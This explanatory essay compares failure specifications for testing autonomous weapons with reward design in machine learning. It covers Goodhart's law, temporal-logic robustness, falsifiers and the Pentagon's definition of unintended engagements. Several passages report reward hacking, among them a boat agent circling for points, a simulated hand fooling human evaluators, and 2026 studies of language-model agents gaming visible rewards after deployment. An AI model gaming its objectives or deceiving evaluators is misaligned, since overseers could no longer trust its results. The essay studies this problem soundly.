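# Specifying weapon failures and specifying AI objectives: a comparison

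## Reward functions, failure definitions and Goodhart's law

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries test weapons before fielding them, but live trials are slow and expensive. Engineers therefore try to move part of the testing into simulation, where a computer can run thousands of engagements and sort them into passes and failures. Someone must first write a failure specification, a rule that defines which runs count as failures precisely enough for a program to apply it without human help.

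Engineers who train learning systems write an objective, usually a score, and training changes the system until the score goes up. For about ten years they have documented one particular problem, in which the system scores well but does not do what its designers wanted. A weapons tester who writes a failure specification also turns something people care about into something a machine can count. It matters a good deal whether her specification goes wrong in the same way, because people recognize the worst failures of an autonomous weapon (attacks on the wrong people, unacceptable harm) by judgment rather than measurement.

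### Reward functions and how they miss

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a number for each, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they reward something they can compute. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r* for the true objective, which nobody observes, and r̃ for the proxy used in training. Reward misspecification occurs when r̃ does not preserve the order that r* puts on outcomes, which means that for at least one pair of outcomes, the designers prefer one but the reward function assigns a higher number to the other. Because only the order matters in this definition, a proxy that doubled every true value would not be misspecified.

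The standard example comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributes the problem to a habit of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" for goals that are hard to capture exactly.

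Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues give this definition in *Specification gaming* (2020), and they had collected around 60 cases. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up, but designers can easily omit one of these requirements. Having people judge the behavior instead of writing a formula does not prevent specification gaming either. In another case, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluators believe it had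 grasped the object.

Krakovna and her co-authors also argue that a weak learning algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong specification, and so does roughly what the designer meant, whereas a strong one finds it. The same small error therefore does more harm as optimizers improve.

The boat agent learned its exploit in training, and much of the early literature concerns training. Language models have extended the problem beyond training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in a task description after deployment, in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no training on the task earn high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them, and that reinforcement learning does not correct this.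 A tester can therefore no longer assume that a system will attempt a test as intended just because nobody trained it on that test.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same difficulty earlier. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four mechanisms. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and imagine a regulator who sees only M and keeps whatever scores above a threshold. The weapons examples that follow are invented.

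The regressional variant requires only noise in the metric. If M = G + noise, selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise. If G and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²_G and σ²_N, the expected value of G given a score of m is m × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_N). With equal variances, half of any score above zero is, on average, noise. A buyer who picks the missile seeker with the fewest recorded failures out of twenty should therefore expect more failures in service than the trials showed. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no choice of metric avoids this effect, though the selected seeker is still expected to perform better than one chosen at random.

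In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for a metric pushes the system into conditions where the metric's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Drones that keep farther from people may harm fewer of them in ordinary runs, but a drone tuned to maximize distance stays so far away that its camera cannot tell a truck from an ambulance.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. If operators of accurate weapons seldom press "abort", a developer can lower the abort count by making the button harder to reach, but this will not make the weapon more accurate. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, such as a contractor who learns which decoys the test range uses and tunes the target classifier to them.

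The damage from over-optimization depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same simple model, in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the law is weak. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the law can become strong, meaning that the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric. In simulation, small errors everywhere are therefore less of a problem than rare, large ones. If a simulator is nearly always accurate but occasionally produces an absurd collision, a search for the worst run will tend to return that collision.

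### Traces, oracles and falsification

A simulated test produces a trace, the time-stamped record of one run of a system and its surroundings. An oracle then decides whether the run passed or failed. The oracle may be a program or a panel of officers, but in automated testing it is usually a formula. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe a car's trace as a sequence of paired states, one for the tested vehicle and one for the objects around it. The oracle returns "pass" or "fail" for each property that the testers have written as a condition on those states.

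Many engineers write such conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its smallest pieces are inequalities, such as "distance is at least 50". Engineers join the pieces with "not" and "and", and with words for time: "always", "eventually", "until". Take a drone that must always keep at least 50 m away from the nearest person during a five-second pass. With d(t) for the distance in meters at second t, the formula is

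G[0,5] (d(t) ≥ 50)

where G, for "globally", means "always". The formula is either true or false of a trace. The logic also assigns each trace a number, its robustness, which tells how far the trace is from violating the formula. For a single inequality the number is the margin, d(t) − 50. For "always" it is the smallest margin anywhere in the window:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 50)

Here are two invented runs, with one reading per second.

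| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 120 | 90 | 64 | 53 | 58 | 75 |
| Run A, margin | 70 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 120 | 88 | 60 | 47 | 49 | 70 |
| Run B, margin | 70 | 38 | 10 | −3 | −1 | 20 |

Run A has robustness +3 and passes, while Run B has robustness −3 and fails. Each score depends only on the moment with the smallest margin, so a run that dips to 47 m for one second scores the same as one that stays at 47 m for the whole pass. Among the other operators, "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "eventually" takes the largest value in the window, where "always" takes the smallest.

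Because robustness is a number, testing becomes an optimization problem. Given a model of the system and a formula, falsification is the problem of finding an input whose trace violates the formula. A falsifier is a program that does this by lowering robustness until it drops below zero. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated vehicle whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The falsifier chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards brings the vehicle to 119.6 within the window, a near miss with robustness +0.42. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, a counterexample with robustness −0.21.

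In the near miss, the vehicle goes over 120 just after the twentieth second, when the window has closed. If the rule's author wanted the vehicle to stay under 120, both runs are failures, but the formula catches only one. It misses the other because of the window a person chose, not because of an error in the logic.

Falsifiers are getting stronger. The usual ones treat the simulator as a black box and search it numerically, and adaptive stress testing, a close relative, uses a reinforcement-learning agent for the search. Arjomandbigdeli and his co-authors used a large language model that had access to the signal names and the position of the worst moment in the trace. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, and on six it typically found a violation on the first try. This saves testers time, but by Krakovna's argument about strong optimizers,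 it also gives them more reason to care whether the formula describes the failures they are worried about.

Robustness can itself be a faulty proxy for the formula. Some researchers have replaced the minimum with smooth approximations that are easier to optimize. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, by Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, shows that one such approximation, unlike the minimum, can assign a positive number to a trace that violates the rule, which makes violations harder to find.

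### Two optimizers on one formula

The same number serves the people who build the system. Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues, in *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*, call falsification and control dual tasks: a falsifier looks for an input that makes the system break the formula, and a control algorithm looks for one that makes the system satisfy it. Chen and colleagues likewise describe engineers who tune a controller's parameters to make robustness as large as possible. Write θ for the design of the system, u for everything in its surroundings that a tester can vary, and φ for the failure specification. Development and testing together then aim at

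max over θ, min over u, of ρ(φ, trace(θ, u))

The falsifier varies the surroundings to reach a recorded failure, while the developer, or an automated training process, varies the system to avoid one. If φ captured exactly the failures that matter, each counterexample would reveal a real defect and each repair would remove one. When φ is only a proxy, both optimizers exploit its errors. The falsifier finds recorded failures that don't matter, and the developer or training process changes the system in ways that leave real failures unrecorded.

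A falsifier pushed hard to find failures returns ones that do not matter. The best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that most programs that generate dangerous traffic optimize for collisions, and so mix crashes the car should have avoided with crashes no driver could have avoided. They built a generator that targets only avoidable crashes. They count a crash against the car if a careful and competent driver, as described in a United Nations regulation, would have avoided it. By this test, 88.7 percent of their generator's collisions were the car's fault, about twice the share for the best competing generator. More than half of that competitor's collisions therefore told engineers little about the car.

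Other testers report the same kind of waste. Li and colleagues call it false rejection and blame test methods that ignore what the vehicle can physically do, for example by having another car cut across its path too late for any brakes to prevent a crash. Two practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) warned that search can produce unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios. Simulators can also cause false failures, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls a failure valid only if it recurs when the same test runs in other simulators.

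A drawback of Xiao's remedy is that the careful driver is itself a model. The share of attributable collisions was 79.7 percent with a Japanese version of the model and 97.1 percent with a third standard. Only 73.8 percent of the collisions counted against the car under all three. The reference driver now determines which failures matter, instead of the collision formula. This gives a better answer, but the answer still depends on how someone wrote the driver model.

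On the developer's side, over-optimization produces systems whose real failures go unrecorded. Under the 50 m rule, a drone that hovers at 51 m and fires into a crowd has a robustness of +1 for the whole flight. No falsifier working from that formula will report the attack, however good its search, and a developer who tunes the drone against the formula gets no signal that anything is wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that a search without counterexamples should not imply safety. They are referring to violations that the search missed, but the warning applies with more force to harm that the formula doesn't cover.

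Li and colleagues describe a related error, false acceptance, in which a system passes a test by luck or because the threshold is loose. Their example is a car that approaches a green light at a speed that lets it through without adjustment, so careful and reckless driving look identical. This flaw in test design can occur without any optimization, but optimization makes it worse by favoring whichever systems the loose threshold lets through.

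Machine learning researchers call the developer's version specification overfitting. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system's excessive focus on specified metrics at the expense of the broader requirement or the task itself. The survey examined 74 papers that measured some extra property, such as fairness or robustness to disturbance. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the metric, and 48 studied how the attempt affected other measures. Fifty-nine offered no advice on how developers should use the metric. The survey documents how rarely researchers guard against specification overfitting, but does not establish how often it occurs.

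A spurious failure is easier to catch than an unrecorded one. It produces a trace, which an engineer can replay and discard if she sees that no brakes would have helped. This takes her time, and if nobody checks the trace, it may lead to an unjustified rejection. An unrecorded failure produces no trace to check. Testing against a written specification therefore tends to correct the falsifier's mistakes but not the developer's, unless someone also inspects the passing runs.

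### Why distance is easy to specify and engagement errors are not

Collision and miss distance suit this method almost perfectly. A simulator records the position of every object at every instant, so distance can be calculated by subtracting positions, and a collision is a distance of zero. The margin shrinks smoothly as a collision gets closer, which gives the falsifier a gradient to follow. Two engineers with the same trace will get the same number. Abou-Mrad and colleagues say one advantage of formal requirements is that their meaning is "not open to interpretation."

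Even for cars, defining failure takes some judgment. In workshop slides, the Toyota Research Institute of North America calls the requirement "never crash" insufficient and asks what exception should follow it. But the exceptions for cars mostly concern braking distances and right of way, much of which engineers can compute.

Engagement errors are different in kind because a person has to judge whether one occurred. US policy defines unintended engagements, roughly, as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. No sensor measures whether an attack was intended or damage was unacceptable. Roth and colleagues borrow a relevant distinction from software engineering: a requirement concerns the world, while a specification may use only what the world and the machine share. Their main example is fairness, a construct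 that nobody can observe directly, so engineers infer it from observable proxies, which requires assumptions. A commander's intent is also such a construct. A tester can record which vehicle the missile hit, how far the vehicle was from a building, and the classifier's reported confidence, but these are all proxies for whether the strike was the one the commander wanted.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that traditional testing assumes people can specify behavior well enough for an oracle to tell acceptable behavior from incorrect behavior. In their counterexample, a command system reorders priorities during an operation. The oracle cannot tell whether the system did so because new intelligence justified the change or because it misread what the commander wanted, since the observable outcome is the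 same.

A formula's robustness score depends only on the trace, so two runs with identical traces receive identical scores. If one run is a failure and the other is not, no formula over those signals can classify both correctly. The tester has to add information to the record. Logs of the system's internal steps may help in some cases. In others, the missing information is a person's ruling on what the commander meant, and the formula then only reproduces that person's verdict.

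## The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, written as a formula

The glossary of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a one-sentence definition of an unintended engagement, the event that the department's rules on autonomous weapons are meant to prevent. The directive governs how the US military develops, tests and fields these weapons, and it is written for officials, lawyers and commanders. A tester who wants a program to find unintended engagements has to turn the sentence into a formula and decide, for each term, whether a simulator records it or a person has to judge it.

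### Failure and unintended engagement

The glossary defines failure broadly as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". An engineer can check whether a weapon works as designed by comparing it with its drawings and code. That comparison can't show whether the weapon works as intended, because designers sometimes build exactly what they specified and then find that they specified the wrong thing. The CoastRunners boat, for example, worked as designed when it circled a lagoon for points. Because the definition includes "perceived" losses, a weapon also counts as having failed when its operator wrongly thinks it has stopped responding, even if every component is sound.

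The Pentagon's list of causes includes many that a simulator can reproduce, such as jamming, decoys, coding errors and lost communications. The last cause listed is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". No one can program these on purpose, but a falsifier that varies conditions widely may produce some by chance.

In the paper, minimizing failure means that the military must bring the probability and consequences of unintended engagements down "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

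Anyone who has designed a reward function will see why they added that. If an objective only penalizes bad outcomes, doing nothing gets a perfect score. The directive's authors ruled out this trivial solution in advance. They also changed the type of problem, because in spite of the word "minimizing", their definition amounts to two thresholds:

risk of unintended engagements ≤ α, and mission performance ≥ μ

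A weapon whose risk is already below α gains nothing from reducing that risk further. This removes some of the pressure a single score creates, although a developer still has good reason to maximize mission performance. The directive gives no value for α or μ. It makes the under secretary of defense for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and mission objectives differ from weapon to weapon.

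An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" as targets. It includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning harm to bystanders and their property beyond the limits set by the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may fire).

For many new autonomous weapons, senior officials judge whether the design is good enough. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. Before development, they verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets "consistent with commander and operator intent". Certain defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can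 waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also calls for automated tools such as simulation, "whenever feasible", to check that later software changes have not degraded critical safety features. Three officials cannot watch thousands of simulated engagements, so testers need a written rule for judging them.

### Earlier and proposed wordings

Small differences in wording change which runs count as failures. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as its most recent update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that an official described that update as a clarification rather than a major change, but it changed the definition in ways that matter for a formula. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered only force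 "resulting in damage" and referred to what "human operators" had meant to attack, without mentioning commanders at that point.

Suppose a drone fires at a farmer and misses. The 2012 wording does not cover the shot because it did no damage. The 2023 wording covers it because the drone used force against him. Now suppose fragments from a strike on a tank break a shop window. Read literally, the 2012 text makes this an unintended engagement, because nobody intended the shop as a target. Under the 2023 text, the broken window is collateral damage, which counts only if the level is unacceptable.

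The 2023 text also added commanders, which made the definition ambiguous. Suppose an operator deliberately attacks a truck that the commander wanted left alone. This is an unintended engagement if "commanders or operators did not intend" means that at least one of them did not intend the attack, but not if it means that neither intended it. A programmer would have to choose one of these readings.

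The wording may change again. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The annual review is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would offset those risks if the new version compressed testing (Gallego 2026). It is unclear whether the department met its early September deadline. On November 3, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026) still quoted the 2023 text as the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which is weak evidence that no replacement was public by then.

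Much of the debate about the update concerns which systems count as autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for tightening the directive's definitions. CSIS proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, testers would have to start their trace earlier, when the software first proposes a target, because an error at that stage can lead to a mistaken attack even if the missile works flawlessly.

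The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill on June 10, 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put the directive's review process into law, along with the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. As of July 2026, the bill was still a committee draft.

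The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on June 8, is the only bill examined here that would put the term "unintended engagement" into statute. His version returns to the earlier phrases "resulting in damage" and "human operators", and it drops the word "unacceptable". Applying it would still require judgment, because the permitted level of collateral damage depends on the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If Congress passed the bill and the department kept its 2023 wording, the missed shot at the farmer would be an unintended engagement under the directive but not under the statute. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, defines 18 terms, but not "failure" or "unintended engagement". It would, however, require officials to document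 a system's known failure modes before approving its deployment.

### Translating the definition

Take the 2023 wording. For every person or object x, a first translation is

G ( fire(x) → ( intended(x) and harm(x) ≤ limit(x) ) )

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that at every moment, if the weapon uses force against x, then x is an intended target and the expected harm to others stays within a limit.

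| Term | What a simulator can log | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| fire(x) | Time, weapon, aim point, impact | Whether a warning shot or a jamming signal counts as force "against" x |
| intended(x) | Target lists, orders, the operator's selections | Whether x is something the commander wanted attacked, and whose intent governs if the operator's differs |
| harm(x) | Simulated deaths, injuries and damage | Which harms count, and how much |
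| limit(x) | Any number entered before the run | The number itself, given the law and the value of the target |

The way an operator chooses a target determines how much of "intended" a log can record. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. For such a weapon, a program can check whether x is on the operator's list. A rule in Schiff's Senate bill works the same way. If an unmanned system loses communications, it must not select and attack anything that an authorized operator has not already selected.

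An autonomous weapon finds its own targets, so the operator may have specified the intended targets only by a description, such as "enemy armored vehicles in this valley". An abandoned tank with children playing on it fits that description, but few commanders who gave the order would want the tank destroyed while the children were there. If the weapon destroyed it, neither the order nor the trace would be enough to determine whether the engagement was unintended.

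Even a list of target coordinates can mislead. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a warehouse that she believes holds ammunition, but families are sheltering inside. An oracle that compares coordinates will return a pass because she intended to hit that building and it is on the list, even though she did not intend to hit a shelter.

Harm is difficult partly because the trace of one run records the harm that happened, whereas the formula requires the harm that should have been expected. A tester can estimate expected harm by restarting the simulation many times from the moment of firing. If 100 restarts injure 40 bystanders in total, the expected harm is 0.4 injuries per strike. But the tester must first specify who is a bystander in the simulation, and she still needs a limit on expected harm, which even experts disagree about.

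One requirement in the directive does translate well. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise must break off or get further input from an operator. Once a commander has drawn a zone and set a deadline, a tester can write:

G ( (outside the zone or past the deadline) → (no firing until new operator input) )

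The commander would use a version of "until" that also holds if the input never comes. Every term is now a position, a clock reading or a button press. She did the difficult part beforehand, when she decided that a line on a map represents her intent well enough.

A developer could satisfy the formula for unintended engagements in every run with a weapon that never fires, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The directive's clause about never engaging targets rules out such a weapon in policy, but a tester has to add a second condition to the test, such as that the weapon hits at least k valid targets by the end of the run.

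Falsifiers also have trouble with the formula because "fire" and "intended" are yes-or-no facts with no natural margin. Suppose the tester scores them +100 for yes and −100 for no, and sets the limit on harm at 1. A strike on an intended target has a robustness of 0.6 if the expected harm is 0.4, and 0.1 if it is 0.9. A strike on the wrong person scores −100. If the weapon almost fires at the wrong person but doesn't, the score is the same as if that person had never come into view. The falsifier can therefore move step by step toward excessive harm, but it can find a wrong target only by luck.

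The weapon's target classifier, the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, already produces a confidence score for each object. The tester could restore the margin by replacing intended(x) with "confidence of at least 0.9". The number would then change smoothly again and the search would speed up, but the oracle would rely on the weapon's own output to decide whether the weapon chose the right target.

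### Three invented systems

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs three systems through the same simulated engagements and scores each system by adding 1 point per valid hit and subtracting 10 points per violation. System A never fires. For System B, people familiar with the scenario label every object in advance as an intended target or not. For System C, the oracle takes these labels from C's own classifier.

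| System | Valid hits | Recorded violations | Real violations | Recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 0 | 9 | 95 | 5 |

C fires only when its classifier labels an object "intended", and the oracle uses the same label, so the oracle can never record a wrong target. C is by far the best system by the oracle's record, but it is actually barely better than one that never fires.

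C's result does not require deception. C struck 104 times and B struck 82 times. Of C's 22 additional shots, 15 hit valid targets and 7 did not, as one would expect from a classifier that labels doubtful cases as targets. If developers train C on its recorded score, the classifier will become more permissive, because each doubtful shot may add a hit and cannot add a violation. The tester counts hits separately, by counting destroyed target vehicles, so C's nine wrong strikes look like misses. She could find out where those shots landed. If she had instead counted every strike labeled "intended" as a hit, C would have scored 104 and those misses would not appear in the record.

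A heavier penalty does not help. With a penalty of 20 points per violation, C's recorded score stays at 95 because it has no recorded violations, while its true score falls to −85. B's score drops from 60 to 40, so the change penalizes the system with accurate records. The directive's pair of thresholds does not help either. If the tester requires at least 70 hits and at most 3 violations, A has too few hits, while B and C both pass on their recorded results. A buyer who then picks the one with more hits gets C. An independent source for the label would help.

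### When two objectives are hackable

The example satisfies a formal definition from machine learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two different reward functions. The two are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

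J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. Let J₁ be the recorded score, J₂ the true score, π System B and π′ System C. Then J₁(π) = 60 < 95 = J₁(π′) and J₂(π) = 60 > 5 = J₂(π′), so the two scores are hackable. They agree on how System A compares with B and C, since both put A last.

An objective that leaves something out is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three rooms, each equally valuable to its owner. If the reward covers only two of the rooms, the robot can't raise its score by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner values it less. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth less in total than any single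 thing left in. A targeting objective that rewards hits and leaves out harm to civilians falls far short of that condition.

Their main result covers all stochastic policies, which are rules for acting that may choose at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

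The three systems show why if the penalty is lowered to 2 points per violation. B then scores 76 on both counts, and C scores 95 on the record and 77 in truth. Both scores rank the systems A, B, C from lowest to highest, so the record is safe to use within this set of three. Suppose a fourth option draws lots before each trial and runs C nine times in ten and A otherwise. Its recorded score of 85.5 is higher than B's 76, but its true score of 69.3 is lower. Allowing developers to blend behaviors therefore creates a pair that the two scores rank in opposite order.

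The general proof is geometric. The value of a policy depends only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. A policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and a reward function is a direction in that space along which value increases. If two reward functions have different directions, then from any point where small steps in every direction are possible, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. The same is true among nearly optimal policies, because that set also contains such points.

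For finite sets, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that given any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward, still distinguishes some of the policies, and is not hackable. A buyer who picks among three finished weapons is choosing from a finite set, while a training process that adjusts a classifier in tiny steps is not, so the same written test can be harmless for procurement and dangerous as a training signal. But the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that the buyer's proxy is safe. In the original example, with three systems and a penalty of 10, the buyer's proxy was hackable.

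The result shows that a hackable pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since a single reversed pair is enough, however small the difference or unlikely the behavior. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The theorem also applies to rewards that depend on the current state and action, in an environment with finitely many of each, whereas a formula is evaluated over a whole trace. Under the rule about leaving the zone, for example, whether the weapon may fire depends on whether an operator has sent new input, which may have happened a minute ago. Turning this rule into a reward requires adding one bit of memory to the state, which flips when the input arrives. Robustness needs more memory because it is the smallest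 margin in the run, not a sum. A designer can store the smallest margin so far in the state, round it to one of finitely many values, and give it as a reward at the end. The theorem then holds for the enlarged environment, where policies may also depend on the contents of the memory.

The theorem also takes the true reward as given, which is a more awkward limit for weapons. The table's column of real violations assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every case. If two officers would rule differently on a strike, there are two candidates for the true score, and a record that is safe to optimize under one may be hackable under the other.

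### The ethical governor

Engineers have also proposed putting rules like these inside the weapon. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed lethal action against constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any action that violates one. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, stresses that the governor only restrains lethal responses that the rest of the system has already generated, and that Arkin described it as a bottleneck.

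The governor thus enforces during operation the condition that an oracle checks after a test. The weapon may fire at x only if the available data show that x is a legitimate target and that the harm is within bounds. If the governor and the oracle take their labels from the same classifier, the weapon will satisfy the formula in every test run, regardless of whom it harms. System C could therefore be a weapon whose governor works perfectly.

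Musandu objects that the governor can examine only a finite set of behaviors, does not learn, and depends on people to adjust it. He also suspects that real situations will arise that its constraints don't cover, and that it will block many legitimate attacks, which would make the weapon more like System A.

A more basic objection is that the governor relies on its inputs to supply the difficult judgments. A constraint such as "do not attack non-combatants" is easy to enforce once something has labeled each person a combatant or a non-combatant, but the labeling is the difficult part. Musandu's own alternative has the same weakness. The weapon builds a "codified key" for each target it senses, then applies rules to the key to decide whether to attack. The key has fields for whether the target is hostile, friendly or neutral, whether it is a combatant, and what it is worth, including "human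 life value", so whoever or whatever fills in those fields has made the decision. Musandu does leave military necessity, and the overall proportionality of an operation, to the people who deploy the weapon.

Schiff's Senate bill could bring the problem back in legislation. It would require systems to obtain a commander's review before taking actions "likely to result in unintended engagement". The software would therefore have to estimate how likely it is that a person did not intend the target. A system with an overconfident classifier would request review too rarely, and least often when the classifier is confidently wrong.

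Arkin defends his approach, in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and elsewhere, by arguing that soldiers also misjudge targets and that some commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge. He concludes that a robot could save lives without being perfect, as long as it was better than the people it replaced. This standard is reasonable and doesn't require a complete definition of an unintended engagement, but it does require a count of wrongful attacks by robots and by soldiers, with labels that come from neither. If System C's own classifier supplied the labels, it would count none of System C's attacks as wrongful, and System C would score better than any human unit that had ever made a mistake.

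## Adaptive stress testing of a self-driving car

A simulator can detect that a car has hit a pedestrian without anyone having to judge what a commander intended, as they would for an unintended engagement. Self-driving cars are therefore good for testing whether a failure specification goes wrong when a search optimizes against it. If the search returns useless failures even for collisions, weapons testers should expect at least as much trouble with unintended engagements.

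Much of the evidence comes from adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to make another system fail. The agent controls the system's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements or the errors in a sensor's readings. A run counts as a failure if it ends in E, a set of states the tester defines. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path into E, whereas an ordinary falsifier looks for the worst violation of a formula. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that in many domains "failures can almost always be reached". For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the self-driving car's lane too late for it to react. They expected that favoring probable events would make the failures more relevant.

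### How the search works

The tester needs a simulator, the set E and a probability model p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of each disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. The task is to

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x₍T−1₎ | s₍T−1₎), with the final state s₍T₎ in E

At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances one step, and the system under test reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of the disturbance and whether the new state is in E. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out. Over many runs, the agent learns which disturbances earn the most reward. The agent doesn't need access to the system's code.

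Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, lay out the parts of the reward.

| Reward | When the agent receives it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run reaches E | The tester's definition of failure |
| −α | Time runs out without a failure | A large constant that the tester picks |
| −β × distance | Time runs out without a failure | An optional hint that the tester adds, such as the final gap between car and pedestrian |
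| log p(x given s) | Every other step | The probability model, or a substitute for it |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. Suppose one route to a crash takes ten mild disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each, and another takes nine disturbances at 0.9 and one very unlikely event at 0.0001. The log probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first route and −10.2 for the second, so the agent should settle on the first.

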